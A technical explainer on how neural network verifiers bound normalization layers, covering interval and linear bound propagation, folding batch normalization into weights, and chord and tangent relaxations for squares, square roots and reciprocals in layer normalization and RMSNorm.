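# Bounding normalization layers, reciprocals and square roots in verified neural networks

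## What a verifier computes and what normalization layers do

Neural network verification proves statements about every input in a set, whereas testing tries only some of them. The standard problem is to determine which outputs a trained network can give when its input may lie anywhere in a small region around a known example. A typical result is a proof that a network will give an image the same label if each pixel changes by up to some small amount. A program called a verifier finds such proofs by computing bounds on the network's values, one operation at a time. Most operations, such as multiplication by fixed weights, addition and simple activation functions, are easy to bound. Normalization layers, which rescale the values inside a network to make training smoother, can be much harder. Some divide by a quantity that depends on the uncertain input, so the verifier needs bounds on a mean,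 a square root, a reciprocal and a product.

Testing can miss inputs that change a network's answer, but a proof has to account for them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight whose pixels can each change by up to 0.1. A standard attack with 200 gradient steps and 10 random restarts found no image that changed the network's answer, but exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

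### Perturbation sets and sound bounds

The perturbation set is the set of inputs that a proof must cover. It usually contains every input $x$ within a distance ε, called the radius, of a given input $x_0$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, each coordinate may change by up to ε independently, while the $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) compares the two on an image of a digit with one bright dot added. The dotted image is at distance 1 from the original under both, but the all-black and all-white images, which show no digit, are also within $\ell_\infty$ distance 1 of the original. For text, *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) perturbs the vectors that represent chosen words in a sentence.

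A classifier computes one score per class, so the label is safe if the correct class's score minus each other score stays positive over the whole perturbation set. Finding the exact minimum of that difference is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no efficient general method is known. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Most verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum instead.

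A bound is sound if it holds for every input in the perturbation set. A sound lower bound above zero proves that no input in the set changes the label. If the bound is zero or less, the result is inconclusive, because either some input does change the label or the bound is too loose. The largest ε at which the proof succeeds is the certified radius, so looser bounds mean a smaller certified radius for the same network. As Albarghouthi explains, sound rules for two operations combine into a sound rule for applying one after the other. A verifier therefore needs only one rule for each kind of operation.

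### Interval bounds

The cheapest rules use interval bounds, one lower and one upper number for each neuron. Passing them forward through the layers is interval bound propagation, or IBP. For an affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, Gowal and colleagues track the center $c$ and the radius $r$ of each interval:

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

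Here $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, because multiplying by a negative weight turns a lower bound into an upper one. For an increasing function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which maps $t$ to $\max(0,t)$, the verifier applies the function to both endpoints. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Take two inputs, $x_1$ near 2 and $x_2$ near 1, with ε = 0.5 in the $\ell_\infty$ distance. Then $x_1$ lies in [1.5, 2.5] and $x_2$ in [0.5, 1.5]. Let an affine layer with two neurons compute

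$$a_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad a_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The centers are 3 and 1, and both radii are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so $a_1$ lies in [2, 4] and $a_2$ in [0, 2].

Each interval is exact on its own, but together they allow pairs $(a_1, a_2)$ that cannot occur. For example, $a_1 = 4$ requires $x_1 = 2.5$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, so $a_2$ must equal 1. The pairs that can occur fill a diamond with half the area of the box that the two intervals describe.

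The loss appears when a later step combines the two neurons. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are class scores and we want to prove that $a_1$ is always larger. Subtracting the intervals puts $a_1 - a_2$ in [0, 4], which includes 0, so the proof fails because it can't rule out a tie. In fact $a_1 - a_2 = 2x_2$, which lies in [1, 3]. At the network's output, Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by multiplying the comparison of scores into the last affine layer before they compute any bound, which gives [1, 3] in this example. This works because two consecutive affine steps are equivalent to one, so it doesn't help when there is a nonlinear operation between them.

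### Linear bounds, backward substitution and zonotopes

Linear bounds keep the dependence on the input. Instead of two numbers, the verifier holds two linear functions that enclose a neuron's value:

$$\underline{w}^\top x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{w}^\top x + \overline{b} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the perturbation set.}$$

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues name CROWN and DeepPoly as the representative methods of this family. For an affine layer, both functions are the layer's own formula, so the subtraction above gives exactly $2x_2$. Over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ε around $x_0$, the minimum of a linear bound $w^\top x + b$ is $w^\top x_0 + b$ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For $2x_2$ that is 2 − 0.5 · 2 = 1, which is positive and so proves that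 $a_1$ always wins.

Nonlinear operations need a relaxation, meaning simpler bounds that enclose the operation over the range of its input. Extend the example with a neuron $r = \max(0,\, a_2 - 1)$ and an output $y = a_1 - r$. While $a_2$ stays in [0, 2], $r$ is at least 0 and at most $a_2/2$, the chord through the curve's two endpoints. In a lower bound on $y$ the neuron $r$ carries a minus sign, so its upper bound has to take its place:

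$$y \;\ge\; a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 \;=\; \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac32 x_2 \;\ge\; 1.5.$$

Interval bounds give only 2 − 1 = 1, and the true minimum is 2. Both computed bounds are sound, and neither is exact.

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, computes bounds by backward substitution, starting at an output neuron and working toward the input. At each layer it replaces every nonlinear function with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the function's coefficient, and multiplies through by the weights, until only input variables are left. For networks with over 10,000 neurons, it produced a certified bound in about a minute on one processor core. Xu and colleagues extended the procedure from layered networks to any computation that can be drawn as a graph without loops, and their library auto_LiRPA offers interval, forward and backward bounds.

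The line $a_2/2$ is valid only because $a_2$ was already known to lie in [0, 2]. Every relaxation needs such a range in advance, and a wide range usually makes the relaxation loose, which widens later ranges. This matters a good deal for normalization. Computing each range by a full backward pass takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues also describe hybrids that use IBP for the intermediate ranges and a backward pass only for the output.

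Zonotopes are another way to keep relations between neurons. A zonotope is a set written as a center plus a sum of generator vectors, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. With scaling numbers $e_1$ and $e_2$, the inputs of the example are $2 + 0.5e_1$ and $1 + 0.5e_2$, and the layer gives

$$a_1 = 3 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2, \qquad a_2 = 1 + 0.5e_1 - 0.5e_2.$$

That is exactly the diamond. Subtraction gives $2 + e_2$, which again has the range [1, 3]. Affine layers act on the coefficients without losing precision. When a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, the zonotope rule Albarghouthi describes adds a generator to cover the relaxation error.

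### The three normalization formulas

Batch normalization came first. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, wanted the distribution of values entering each layer to stay steady while the layers before it were still changing. With higher learning rates and some other adjustments, their image classifier matched the original model's accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Layer normalization and RMSNorm followed, and all three have much the same shape. Each divides by a measure of spread and then multiplies by a learned gain γ. Batch normalization and layer normalization also subtract a mean and add a learned bias β. A small positive smoothing constant δ under the square root prevents division by zero. (Many papers write ε for this constant, which here stands for the radius.)

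For a layer whose values form a vector $a$ with $n$ coordinates, write

$$\mu(a) = \frac1n \sum_j a_j, \qquad \sigma^2(a) = \frac1n \sum_j \bigl(a_j - \mu(a)\bigr)^2, \qquad q(a) = \frac1n \sum_j a_j^2$$

for the mean, the variance and the mean square of its coordinates. The formulas are then:

| Layer | Output at coordinate $i$ | Where the statistics come from |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, training | $\gamma_i \dfrac{a_i - m_i^{\text{batch}}}{\sqrt{v_i^{\text{batch}} + \delta}} + \beta_i$ | mean and variance of neuron $i$ over the examples in the current mini-batch |
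| Batch normalization, inference | $\gamma_i \dfrac{a_i - m_i}{\sqrt{v_i + \delta}} + \beta_i$ | mean and variance of neuron $i$ stored during training |
| Layer normalization | $\gamma_i \dfrac{a_i - \mu(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(a) + \delta}} + \beta_i$ | all $n$ coordinates of the current vector |
| RMSNorm | $\gamma_i \dfrac{a_i}{\sqrt{q(a) + \delta}}$ | all $n$ coordinates of the current vector |

A mini-batch is the small group of examples processed together in one training step. Its statistics suit training, but at inference, when the trained network is used, the output should depend only on the input. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore switch to fixed estimates of the statistics of the whole training population. In practice these are usually running statistics, which are averages that the layer updates during training.

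Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, objected that batch statistics depend on the size of the mini-batch and are poorly suited to recurrent networks, which process sequences of varying length. Their method computes the mean and variance over the neurons in a layer, separately for each example, and does so the same way in training and at inference. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and reported comparable results with 7% to 64% less running time, depending on the model. The normalizing steps of the two methods are identical when the coordinates of $a$ average to zero.

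Neither of these two papers has δ in its main formula. Implementations add it, though not all in the same place. PyTorch's *LayerNorm* puts it under the root, with a default of $10^{-5}$, and *LEMON* (2023) defines RMSNorm the same way, whereas *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) adds it to the standard deviation. A δ of $10^{-5}$ guarantees a divisor of at least about 0.003 under the root but only 0.00001 outside it, so a proof has to use the formula that the network runs.

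Layer normalization centers its input and then scales it. Centering subtracts the mean, which is a linear operation. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) write it as multiplication by the fixed matrix $I - \frac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. If a linear layer comes directly before, centering can be merged into its weights, which is how *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) turns layer normalization into RMSNorm without changing the result. Leaving δ aside, scaling moves the centered vector onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt n$. No matrix can do that, so a verifier cannot treat layer normalization as another affine step. Ni and colleagues proved that layer normalization is nonlinear, and showed that a network built only from linear layers and layer normalization, three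 neurons wide, can fit any labeling of a finite sample if it is deep enough.

### Where the layers stand, and what their statistics depend on

In convolutional networks, Ioffe and Szegedy put batch normalization between the convolution and the activation function. All positions in a feature map, the grid of outputs from one filter, share a single mean and variance. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, represent text as one vector per token and normalize each vector separately. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes a block with one normalization after the attention step and another after the feed-forward step, so even a shallow transformer contains several. The original transformer used layer normalization, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the language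 models that use RMSNorm.

Verification depends on whether the statistics are constants or functions of the uncertain input. The two-neuron layer from before shows the difference. It has $a = (3, 1)$ at the center of the perturbation set and $a = (3, 2)$ at the corner $x = (2.5, 0.5)$, so only $a_2$ changes. We set $γ = 1$ and $β = 0$, and ignore $δ$.

Batch normalization with a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4 maps $a_1$ to (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 at both points, because its output for $a_1$ doesn't depend on $a_2$. RMSNorm maps $a_1$ to 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 at the center and to 3/√6.5 ≈ 1.18 at the corner, because its divisor also depends on $a_2$. However, batch normalization has constant statistics only if the layer uses its stored values. If running statistics are turned off in PyTorch, evaluation uses the current batch's statistics, so one example's output depends on the others in the batch.

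Layer normalization makes the coordinates even more dependent on one another. In this example, the mean of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is $x_1$, so the centered value of $a_1$ is $x_2$. The standard deviation is also $x_2$, so their quotient is 1 at every point of the perturbation set. A verifier that bounds the numerator and divisor separately gets [0.5, 1.5] for each, and dividing the intervals gives [1/3, 3].

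## Batch normalization at inference is an affine map

For a neuron with value $a$, stored mean $m$ and stored variance $v$, the inference formula of batch normalization rearranges to

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{a-m}{\sqrt{v+\delta}}+\beta = s\,a+t, \qquad s=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{v+\delta}}, \qquad t=\beta-s\,m.$$

Both $s$ and $t$ depend only on learned parameters, stored statistics and δ, so their values are known before verification starts. The layer multiplies each neuron by one known number and adds another.

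### Folding the layer into the weights

If a linear layer $a = Wx+b$ comes directly before, substituting it gives

$$y = s(Wx+b-m)+\beta = (sW)\,x + s(b-m)+\beta.$$

A single affine layer with weights $sW$ and bias $s(b-m)+\beta$ therefore computes the same output as the two layers together. Each neuron has its own $s$, which multiplies that neuron's row of $W$. Replacing the two layers with this single layer is called folding. Engineers mostly fold to make networks run faster, and *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) lists savings in both arithmetic and data movement.

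Take $a_1 = x_1+x_2$ from the running example, again with a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, but now with γ = 3 and β = 1. Ignoring δ, $s$ is 3/2 = 1.5 and the new bias is 1.5 · (0 − 2) + 1 = −2, so the folded neuron is

$$y_1 = 1.5x_1+1.5x_2-2.$$

At the center of the perturbation set, where $a_1 = 3$, the two separate steps give 1.5 · (3 − 2) + 1 = 2.5. The folded neuron also gives 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5.

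After a convolution, the rule applies to each channel separately. Since all positions in a feature map share the same $m$, $v$, γ and β, multiplying the channel's filter by $s$ and adjusting its bias gives the right value at every position. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) derives the same rule by treating the convolution as a fully connected layer.

Sometimes the normalization comes before the linear layer. Writing $s$ and $t$ for the vectors of scales and offsets, and $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ for the matrix with $s$ on its diagonal, the pair computes

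$$W\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,x+t\bigr)+b = \bigl(W\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\bigr)x + (Wt+b).$$

Now each entry of $s$ multiplies the column of $W$ for one input, and the offsets are multiplied by $W$ and added to the bias. In a convolution, each entry of $s$ scales the weights for an input channel instead of an output channel.

Folding in this second order gives wrong outputs if the convolution pads its input with zeros. Take a one-dimensional channel with values 4, 4, 4 and a filter that adds up three neighbors, and let the normalization map $z$ to $0.5z-1$. The normalized values are 1, 1, 1, so with a zero added at the left edge the first output is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The folded filter has weights of 0.5 and a bias of −3, and it pads the original values, so its first output is 0.5 · (0 + 4 + 4) − 3 = 1. Padding with 2, which the normalization maps to 0, would correct the error. *SlimONNX*, a tool that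 simplifies networks before verification, turns off this kind of folding for a benchmark of image generators with padded convolutions. The problem does not arise when the convolution comes first, because the padding is then applied before the normalization.

### Folding does not tighten the bounds

In exact arithmetic, a verifier gets the same bounds whether it folds the layer or treats it as a separate step. For interval bounds, the separate step is the usual affine rule with one weight per neuron. Each output depends on only one input coordinate, so an exact interval stays exact. TorchLean's *BatchNorm operator bounds (IBP + affine)*, part of a verification library written for the proof assistant Lean, implements this rule.

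In the example, $a_1$ lies in [2, 4], so the separate step puts $y_1$ in [1, 4]. The folded neuron has center 2.5 and radius 1.5 · 0.5 + 1.5 · 0.5 = 1.5, which gives [1, 4] again. In general, the radius after folding is

$$\bigl|\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\bigr|\,r = \mathrm{diag}(|s|)\,\bigl(|W|\,r\bigr),$$

and the right-hand side is what the verifier gets in two steps. The two agree because every entry of $\mathrm{diag}(s)W$ is a single product. When a verifier merges two general matrices, each entry is a sum whose terms can cancel, and interval bounds computed layer by layer miss the cancellation. That is why merging the comparison of scores into the last layer improved [0, 4] to [1, 3] in the earlier example, while folding batch normalization improves nothing. The documentation of *SlimONNX* lists tighter bounds as a benefit of having fewer nodes, which is true of some merges but not this one.

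Folding also leaves linear bounds unchanged. Suppose backward substitution reaches the normalization with a row of coefficients $\lambda$. Substituting through the two layers separately gives $(\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(s))W$, and substituting through the folded layer gives $\lambda(\mathrm{diag}(s)W)$. These are equal, so every earlier nonlinear operation receives the same coefficients and the verifier picks the same bounding lines for it.

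For zonotopes, let the second neuron $a_2$ have a stored mean of 1 and a stored variance of 0.25, with γ = 1 and β = 0, so that $y_2 = 2a_2-2$. The zonotope becomes

$$y_1 = 2.5+0.75e_1+0.75e_2, \qquad y_2 = e_1-e_2.$$

This is the earlier diamond, moved and stretched, with no new generator.

### How tools import the layer

Since the bounds agree, the choice between folding and a separate step is mostly about compatibility and speed. Networks usually reach a verifier in ONNX, an exchange format that stores a network as a graph of operations. A verifier that has no rule for batch normalization cannot directly read a graph that contains it. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a framework that translates networks for 13 verifiers. The framework folds batch normalization into a preceding convolution or matrix multiplication, or replaces it with an equivalent convolution if there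 is none. It makes these changes by default, according to DNNV's *DNN Simplification*. This let Neurify and Marabou run on networks with batch normalization, which neither explicitly supported at the time.

Verifiers that work on the graph can keep batch normalization as a separate layer. TorchLean's *CROWN Operator Index* lists batch normalization with its own rule, alongside activations and pooling. auto_LiRPA's *Examples* include a seven-layer image classifier with batch normalization. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that converts ONNX graphs into its own representation, then merges operations such as a matrix multiplication and the addition after it.

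A verifier may be given networks with batch normalization either folded or unfolded. *SlimONNX* reports that some networks in the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, had their normalization already folded while others did not. Folding changes the order of the floating-point operations, so the outputs of the two versions can differ in their last digits, as *A JIT Compiler for Neural Network Inference* (2019) points out.

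### Stored variances below one

Batch normalization can still widen intervals. It multiplies the width of each interval by $|\gamma|/\sqrt{v+\delta}$, which with γ = 1 is greater than one whenever $v+\delta$ is below one. In the example, $a_2$ lies in [0, 2] and $y_2$ in [−2, 2], which is twice as wide. The bound on $y_2$ is tight, since the input (1.5, 1.5) gives $y_2=-2$ and the input (2.5, 0.5) gives $y_2=2$, so the function itself spreads its inputs by the same factor. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) makes the same point through the derivative, which is $1/\sqrt{v+\delta}$ when γ = 1, so it is large only when the variance is small.

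With γ = 1 and δ negligible, the new width is the old width divided by the neuron's standard deviation over the training data. A neuron that hardly varied during training can therefore get a very wide interval from a modest perturbation. The smoothing constant limits this widening to a factor of at most about 316 when $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

A wider interval doesn't necessarily weaken the proof, since the next layer's weights may shrink it again. Whether the interval crosses zero can matter more. A ReLU leaves $a_2$ in [0, 2] unchanged, so the verifier can treat the ReLU exactly, but it needs a relaxation for $y_2$ in [−2, 2]. The normalized network is therefore harder to bound at this neuron, whether or not the layer is folded. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) also note that the rescaling can affect the tightness of interval bounds in a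 training method that takes its batch statistics from unperturbed data.

### When folding fails

Folding requires statistics that do not depend on the input. ONNX's *BatchNormalization* has a `training_mode` setting, which is off by default. When it is on, the layer normalizes with the current batch's mean and variance, so a tool that folds the stored values would verify a different function.

A batch of two shows how different that function can be. Let one example have the uncertain value $a_1$ in [2, 4] and the other a fixed value of 2 at the same neuron. The batch mean is halfway between them, so $a_1$ lies $d=(a_1-2)/2$ above the mean and the variance is $d^2$. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalized value is

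$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+\delta}}.$$

For $\delta=10^{-5}$ this is 0 at $a_1=2$ and already above 0.99 at $a_1=2.05$, after which it stays almost flat. No affine function does that.

The verifier has to use the correct stored statistics. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a collection of known software errors, includes batch normalization failures caused by wrong moving statistics and by adding δ outside the square root. TorchLean defines the layer with the stored mean and variance as explicit inputs, and its theorem that the layer is affine holds for those values.

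A nonlinear operation between the linear layer and the normalization also prevents folding backward. Suppose the normalization follows a ReLU and computes $0.5\max(0,a)-1$. For negative $a$ the result is −1, which no ReLU can output, so changing the weights before the ReLU cannot reproduce it. If a linear layer follows the normalization, the tool can fold forward instead. If the normalization sits between two nonlinear operations, the tool can do neither, and the normalization stays in the network as a separate affine step, with no loss of precision for the verifier.

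Branches also complicate folding. If a linear layer's output goes to both a batch normalization layer and an activation function, folding changes the activation's input. *SlimONNX* avoids this by folding only when nothing but the normalization layer uses that output. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general condition. Starting at the normalization layer, its method follows every connection through affine operations such as additions, on the input side or the output side. Folding is possible if, on at least one side, all of these paths end at linear layers. If a linear layer receives the changed value by another route, its weights can be adjusted to undo the change, as long as γ is not zero, but an activation function has no weights to adjust. On ResNet-56, an image classifier with many branches, the method cut inference time by 51%, compared with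 43% for folding only into adjacent layers.

### Instance and group normalization

Some layers resemble batch normalization but have no stored statistics to fold. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) describes these layers and batch normalization with one formula. They differ only in which values share a mean and variance. In a convolutional network, these sets of values are as follows.

| Layer | Values that share a mean and variance | Statistics at inference |
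|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | one channel, at all positions, in all examples of the mini-batch | stored |
| Instance normalization | one channel, at all positions, in one example | computed from the input |
| Group normalization | several channels, at all positions, in one example | computed from the input |
| Layer normalization | all channels, at all positions, in one example | computed from the input |

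Group normalization with a single group is layer normalization, and with one channel per group it is instance normalization. Wu and He introduced group normalization because batch statistics become unreliable in small batches. When they reduced the batch from 32 images per processor to two, their ImageNet classifier's error rose from 23.6% to 34.7% with batch normalization but stayed at 24.1% with group normalization. Small batches are common in object detection, where the images are large. Some detection systems instead freeze batch normalization into a fixed linear layer, which is much easier to verify than group normalization.

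Yvinec and colleagues count group normalization among the fixed affine layers that their folding method covers. This conflicts with Wu and He's definition, in which the mean and variance come from each new input. Fixed weights cannot reproduce such a layer, for the same reason they cannot reproduce layer normalization.

If $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the running example are the values of one channel at two positions, instance normalization computes exactly what layer normalization computed there, and dividing intervals gives equally loose bounds. Shared statistics also connect distant parts of an image, the effect that gives *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) its title. Changing a few pixels in one corner can change the normalized value at every position in the channel, so a perturbation confined to a small patch makes the whole feature map uncertain.

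A verifier for these layers has to bound the mean and variance, because both depend on the uncertain values inside the network. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) do this for networks that map functions to functions, such as weather models. Their method bounds the mean and variance separately for each normalization group.

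## Linear bounds for the square, the square root and the reciprocal

The square, the square root and the reciprocal are the steps of layer normalization and RMSNorm that need a relaxation in one variable. (The product at the end of the layer multiplies two uncertain quantities, so it needs a rule in two variables.)

On positive numbers, the square and the square root increase and the reciprocal decreases, so evaluating each function at the endpoints of the input interval gives its interval bounds. If the input of a square may have either sign, the lower bound is 0. For linear bounds, the verifier encloses the curve between two lines over a known input range $[l,u]$.

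### Chords and tangents

The square is convex, meaning its slope never decreases, and so is the reciprocal on positive numbers. The chord is the straight line joining the curve's endpoints at $l$ and $u$. The chord minus the curve is zero at both ends, and its slope never increases, so between them it can only rise and then fall, without dropping below zero. The chord is therefore an upper bound.

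The tangent to a convex curve at a point $d$ is a lower bound, because the curve's slope is at least the tangent's to the right of $d$ and at most the tangent's to the left. The square root is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, so its tangent is an upper bound and the chord between the interval's endpoints is a lower bound.

| Function | Chord | Tangent at $d$ | Upper bound | Largest gap between chord and curve |
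|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^2$ | $(l+u)\,t-lu$ | $2dt-d^2$ | chord | $\dfrac{(u-l)^2}{4}$ |
| $\sqrt t$ | $\dfrac{t+\sqrt{lu}}{\sqrt l+\sqrt u}$ | $\dfrac{t+d}{2\sqrt d}$ | tangent | $\dfrac{(\sqrt u-\sqrt l)^2}{4(\sqrt l+\sqrt u)}$ |
| $1/t$ | $\dfrac{l+u-t}{lu}$ | $\dfrac{2d-t}{d^2}$ | chord | $\left(\dfrac1{\sqrt l}-\dfrac1{\sqrt u}\right)^2$ |

The gaps follow from a little algebra. For the square, the chord minus the curve is $(t-l)(u-t)$, which is largest at the midpoint. For the root, write $s=\sqrt t$. The curve minus the chord is then

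$$\frac{(s-\sqrt l)(\sqrt u-s)}{\sqrt l+\sqrt u},$$

which is largest when $s$ is halfway between $\sqrt l$ and $\sqrt u$. For the reciprocal, the gap is

$$\frac{l+u}{lu}-\left(\frac{t}{lu}+\frac1t\right).$$

The bracket is smallest at $t=\sqrt{lu}$, where it equals $2/\sqrt{lu}$. What remains is $1/l+1/u-2/\sqrt{lu}$, the square in the table.

On [1, 4], the chord of $\sqrt{t}$ is $(t+2)/3$. The gap between the chord and the root is largest at $t=2.25$, where the chord is 17/12 and the root is 3/2, a difference of 1/12. The chord of $1/t$ on the same interval is $(5-t)/4$. At $t=2$, the chord is 3/4 and the reciprocal is 1/2, a gap of 1/4.

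The verifier is free to choose $d$, and there are two standard choices. Shi and colleagues prefer the midpoint of the range. A line's average over an interval equals its value at the midpoint, so this tangent has the smallest average gap. The other choice is the tangent parallel to the chord, which has the smallest worst-case gap. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, use it in a solver for nonlinear optimization problems that builds on auto_LiRPA. Their tangent points are

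$$d=\left(\frac{\sqrt l+\sqrt u}{2}\right)^2 \text{ for the root}, \qquad d=\sqrt{lu} \text{ for the reciprocal.}$$

For the square the two choices coincide.

For the reciprocal on [1, 4], the parallel tangent is $1-t/4$, which is 0.25 too low at both ends. The midpoint tangent is $0.8-0.16t$, which is 0.36 too low at $t=1$ but only 0.09 too low at $t=4$. If only the smallest reciprocal matters, the midpoint tangent is better here, because it gives a lower bound of 0.16 while the parallel tangent gives 0. The true minimum is 0.25. No single formula for $d$ is best in every network, so some verifiers tune the tangent point by optimization.

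When $l$ falls from 0.25 to 0.01 with $u=4$, the root's gap grows from 0.225 to 0.43, while the reciprocal's grows from 2.25 to 90.25. As $l$ approaches zero, the root's gap approaches $\sqrt u/4=0.5$, while the reciprocal's grows without limit, roughly like $1/l$. The root's slope becomes infinite at zero, so the tangent cannot touch there, but the parallel tangent touches at $u/4$ and has a finite slope. If the range includes zero, no finite line lies above the reciprocal, and Zhou and colleagues' solver splits the range, rewrites the expression or rejects it.

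### Keeping the square's lower bound nonnegative

A sound lower bound on the square can be negative. On [1, 4], for example, the midpoint tangent to the square is $5t-6.25$, which equals −1.25 at $t=1$. This can cause a problem when the verifier averages the bounds on the squares to get a range for the variance and then takes a square root, because the range may include negative numbers, for which the square root is undefined.

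Shi and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by requiring the lower line to be nonnegative over the whole range. If every square has a nonnegative lower bound, so does their average. The requirement restricts the tangent point differently depending on the sign of the input.

Suppose first that $l>0$. The tangent $2dt-d^2$ then has a positive slope, so it is smallest at $t=l$, where it equals $d(2l-d)$. This is nonnegative exactly when $d\le 2l$. The verifier would like the midpoint, so it should take the midpoint if that is allowed and $2l$ otherwise:

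$$d=\min\left(\frac{l+u}{2},\;2l\right).$$

Shi and colleagues correctly derive the inequality $d\le 2l$, but their formula then has a max where it should have a min. The max gives the wrong $d$ whether the midpoint is above or below $2l$. On [1, 4] it gives the midpoint, 2.5, which violates the inequality, whereas the min gives $d=2$ and the line $4t-4$, which is 0 at $t=1$. On [2, 3] the midpoint satisfies the inequality, but the max gives $d=4$, which is outside the interval. The resulting line, $8t-16$, is sound and nonnegative, but at $t=2$ it is 0, while the square is 4 and the midpoint tangent is 3.75.

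A tangent point outside the range is always a poor choice for a curve like this one. On [2, 3], the tangent at 3 lies above the tangent at 4 everywhere, so it is the tighter lower bound. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) proves the corresponding fact for upper bounds. If a line's slope lies outside the range of slopes of the smallest concave function above the curve, a line with a slope at the edge of that range is tighter.

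The max was probably carried over by mistake from the mirror-image case, $u<0$. In that case the tangent slopes down and is smallest at $t=u$, so the requirement becomes $d\ge 2u$, and the max of the midpoint and $2u$ is correct.

The restriction matters whenever $u>3l$, because the midpoint then exceeds $2l$. When the range crosses zero, the lower bound has to be the zero line, because every tangent has the value $-d^2$ at $t=0$, which is negative unless $d=0$. This is common in layer normalization, since a centered coordinate can easily be positive for some inputs and negative for others. Such a coordinate adds nothing to the linear lower bound on the variance. If the range of every coordinate crosses zero, the bound is zero, even when the coordinates can never all be zero at once.

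A lower bound of zero is enough for the square root, but the reciprocal that follows needs a strictly positive one. Shi and colleagues require a strictly positive lower bound for the exponential in the attention step, whose sum is also used in a divisor, and build in a margin of 0.01. Their rule for the square has no such margin. Instead, the smoothing constant δ keeps the divisor at $\sqrt\delta$ or more.

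Zhou and colleagues keep the root defined without restricting the tangent point by intersecting the range computed from linear bounds with the range from interval bounds. On [1, 4], the midpoint tangent gives the square a lower bound of −1.25, but the interval bound is 1, so the intersection starts at 1. The verifier can therefore keep the tangent with the smaller average gap and still pass a valid range to the root. When the input range crosses zero, this also permits a tangent other than the zero line. Zhou and colleagues insist that the solver may use the nonnegativity of an expression only if it has a verified bound that establishes it.

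### Relaxing the root and reciprocal in one step

Normalization needs the root only in order to divide by it. The verifier can therefore treat the two operations as a single function of the variance or mean square $t$,

$$g(t)=(t+\delta)^{-1/2}.$$

Its slope is $-\tfrac12(t+\delta)^{-3/2}$, which is negative and rises toward zero as $t$ grows. So $g$ is decreasing and convex, with the chord above and the tangent below. Write $s=t+\delta$, and let $L=l+\delta$ and $U=u+\delta$ be the ends of its range. The chord has slope

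$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{LU}\,(\sqrt L+\sqrt U)},$$

and the parallel tangent touches the curve at

$$s=\left(\frac{\sqrt{LU}\,(\sqrt L+\sqrt U)}{2}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For $s$ in [1, 4] the chord is $(7-s)/6$, and its largest gap is about 0.127, near $s=2.08$.

Now take two steps instead. The root $v=\sqrt s$ lies in [1, 2], and the upper bound on $1/v$ is the chord $(3-v)/2$. Since $v$ has a negative coefficient, the verifier substitutes the lower bound on $v$, which is the root's chord $(s+2)/3$:

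$$\frac1v\le\frac12\left(3-\frac{s+2}{3}\right)=\frac{7-s}{6}.$$

This is the same line as before, because each chord is exact at both ends of its range, so their composition passes through both endpoints of the combined curve. The one-step rule therefore gives no tighter upper bound, as long as the verifier uses the root's exact range.

A verifier that computes the root's range from the linear bounds alone gets a range that is too wide. The parallel tangent to the root is $(s+2.25)/3$, which allows $v$ to reach 2.083 instead of 2. The reciprocal's chord over this wider range gives 0.52 at $s=4$, while the one-step chord gives 0.5. Intersecting the range with the interval bound makes it exact again.

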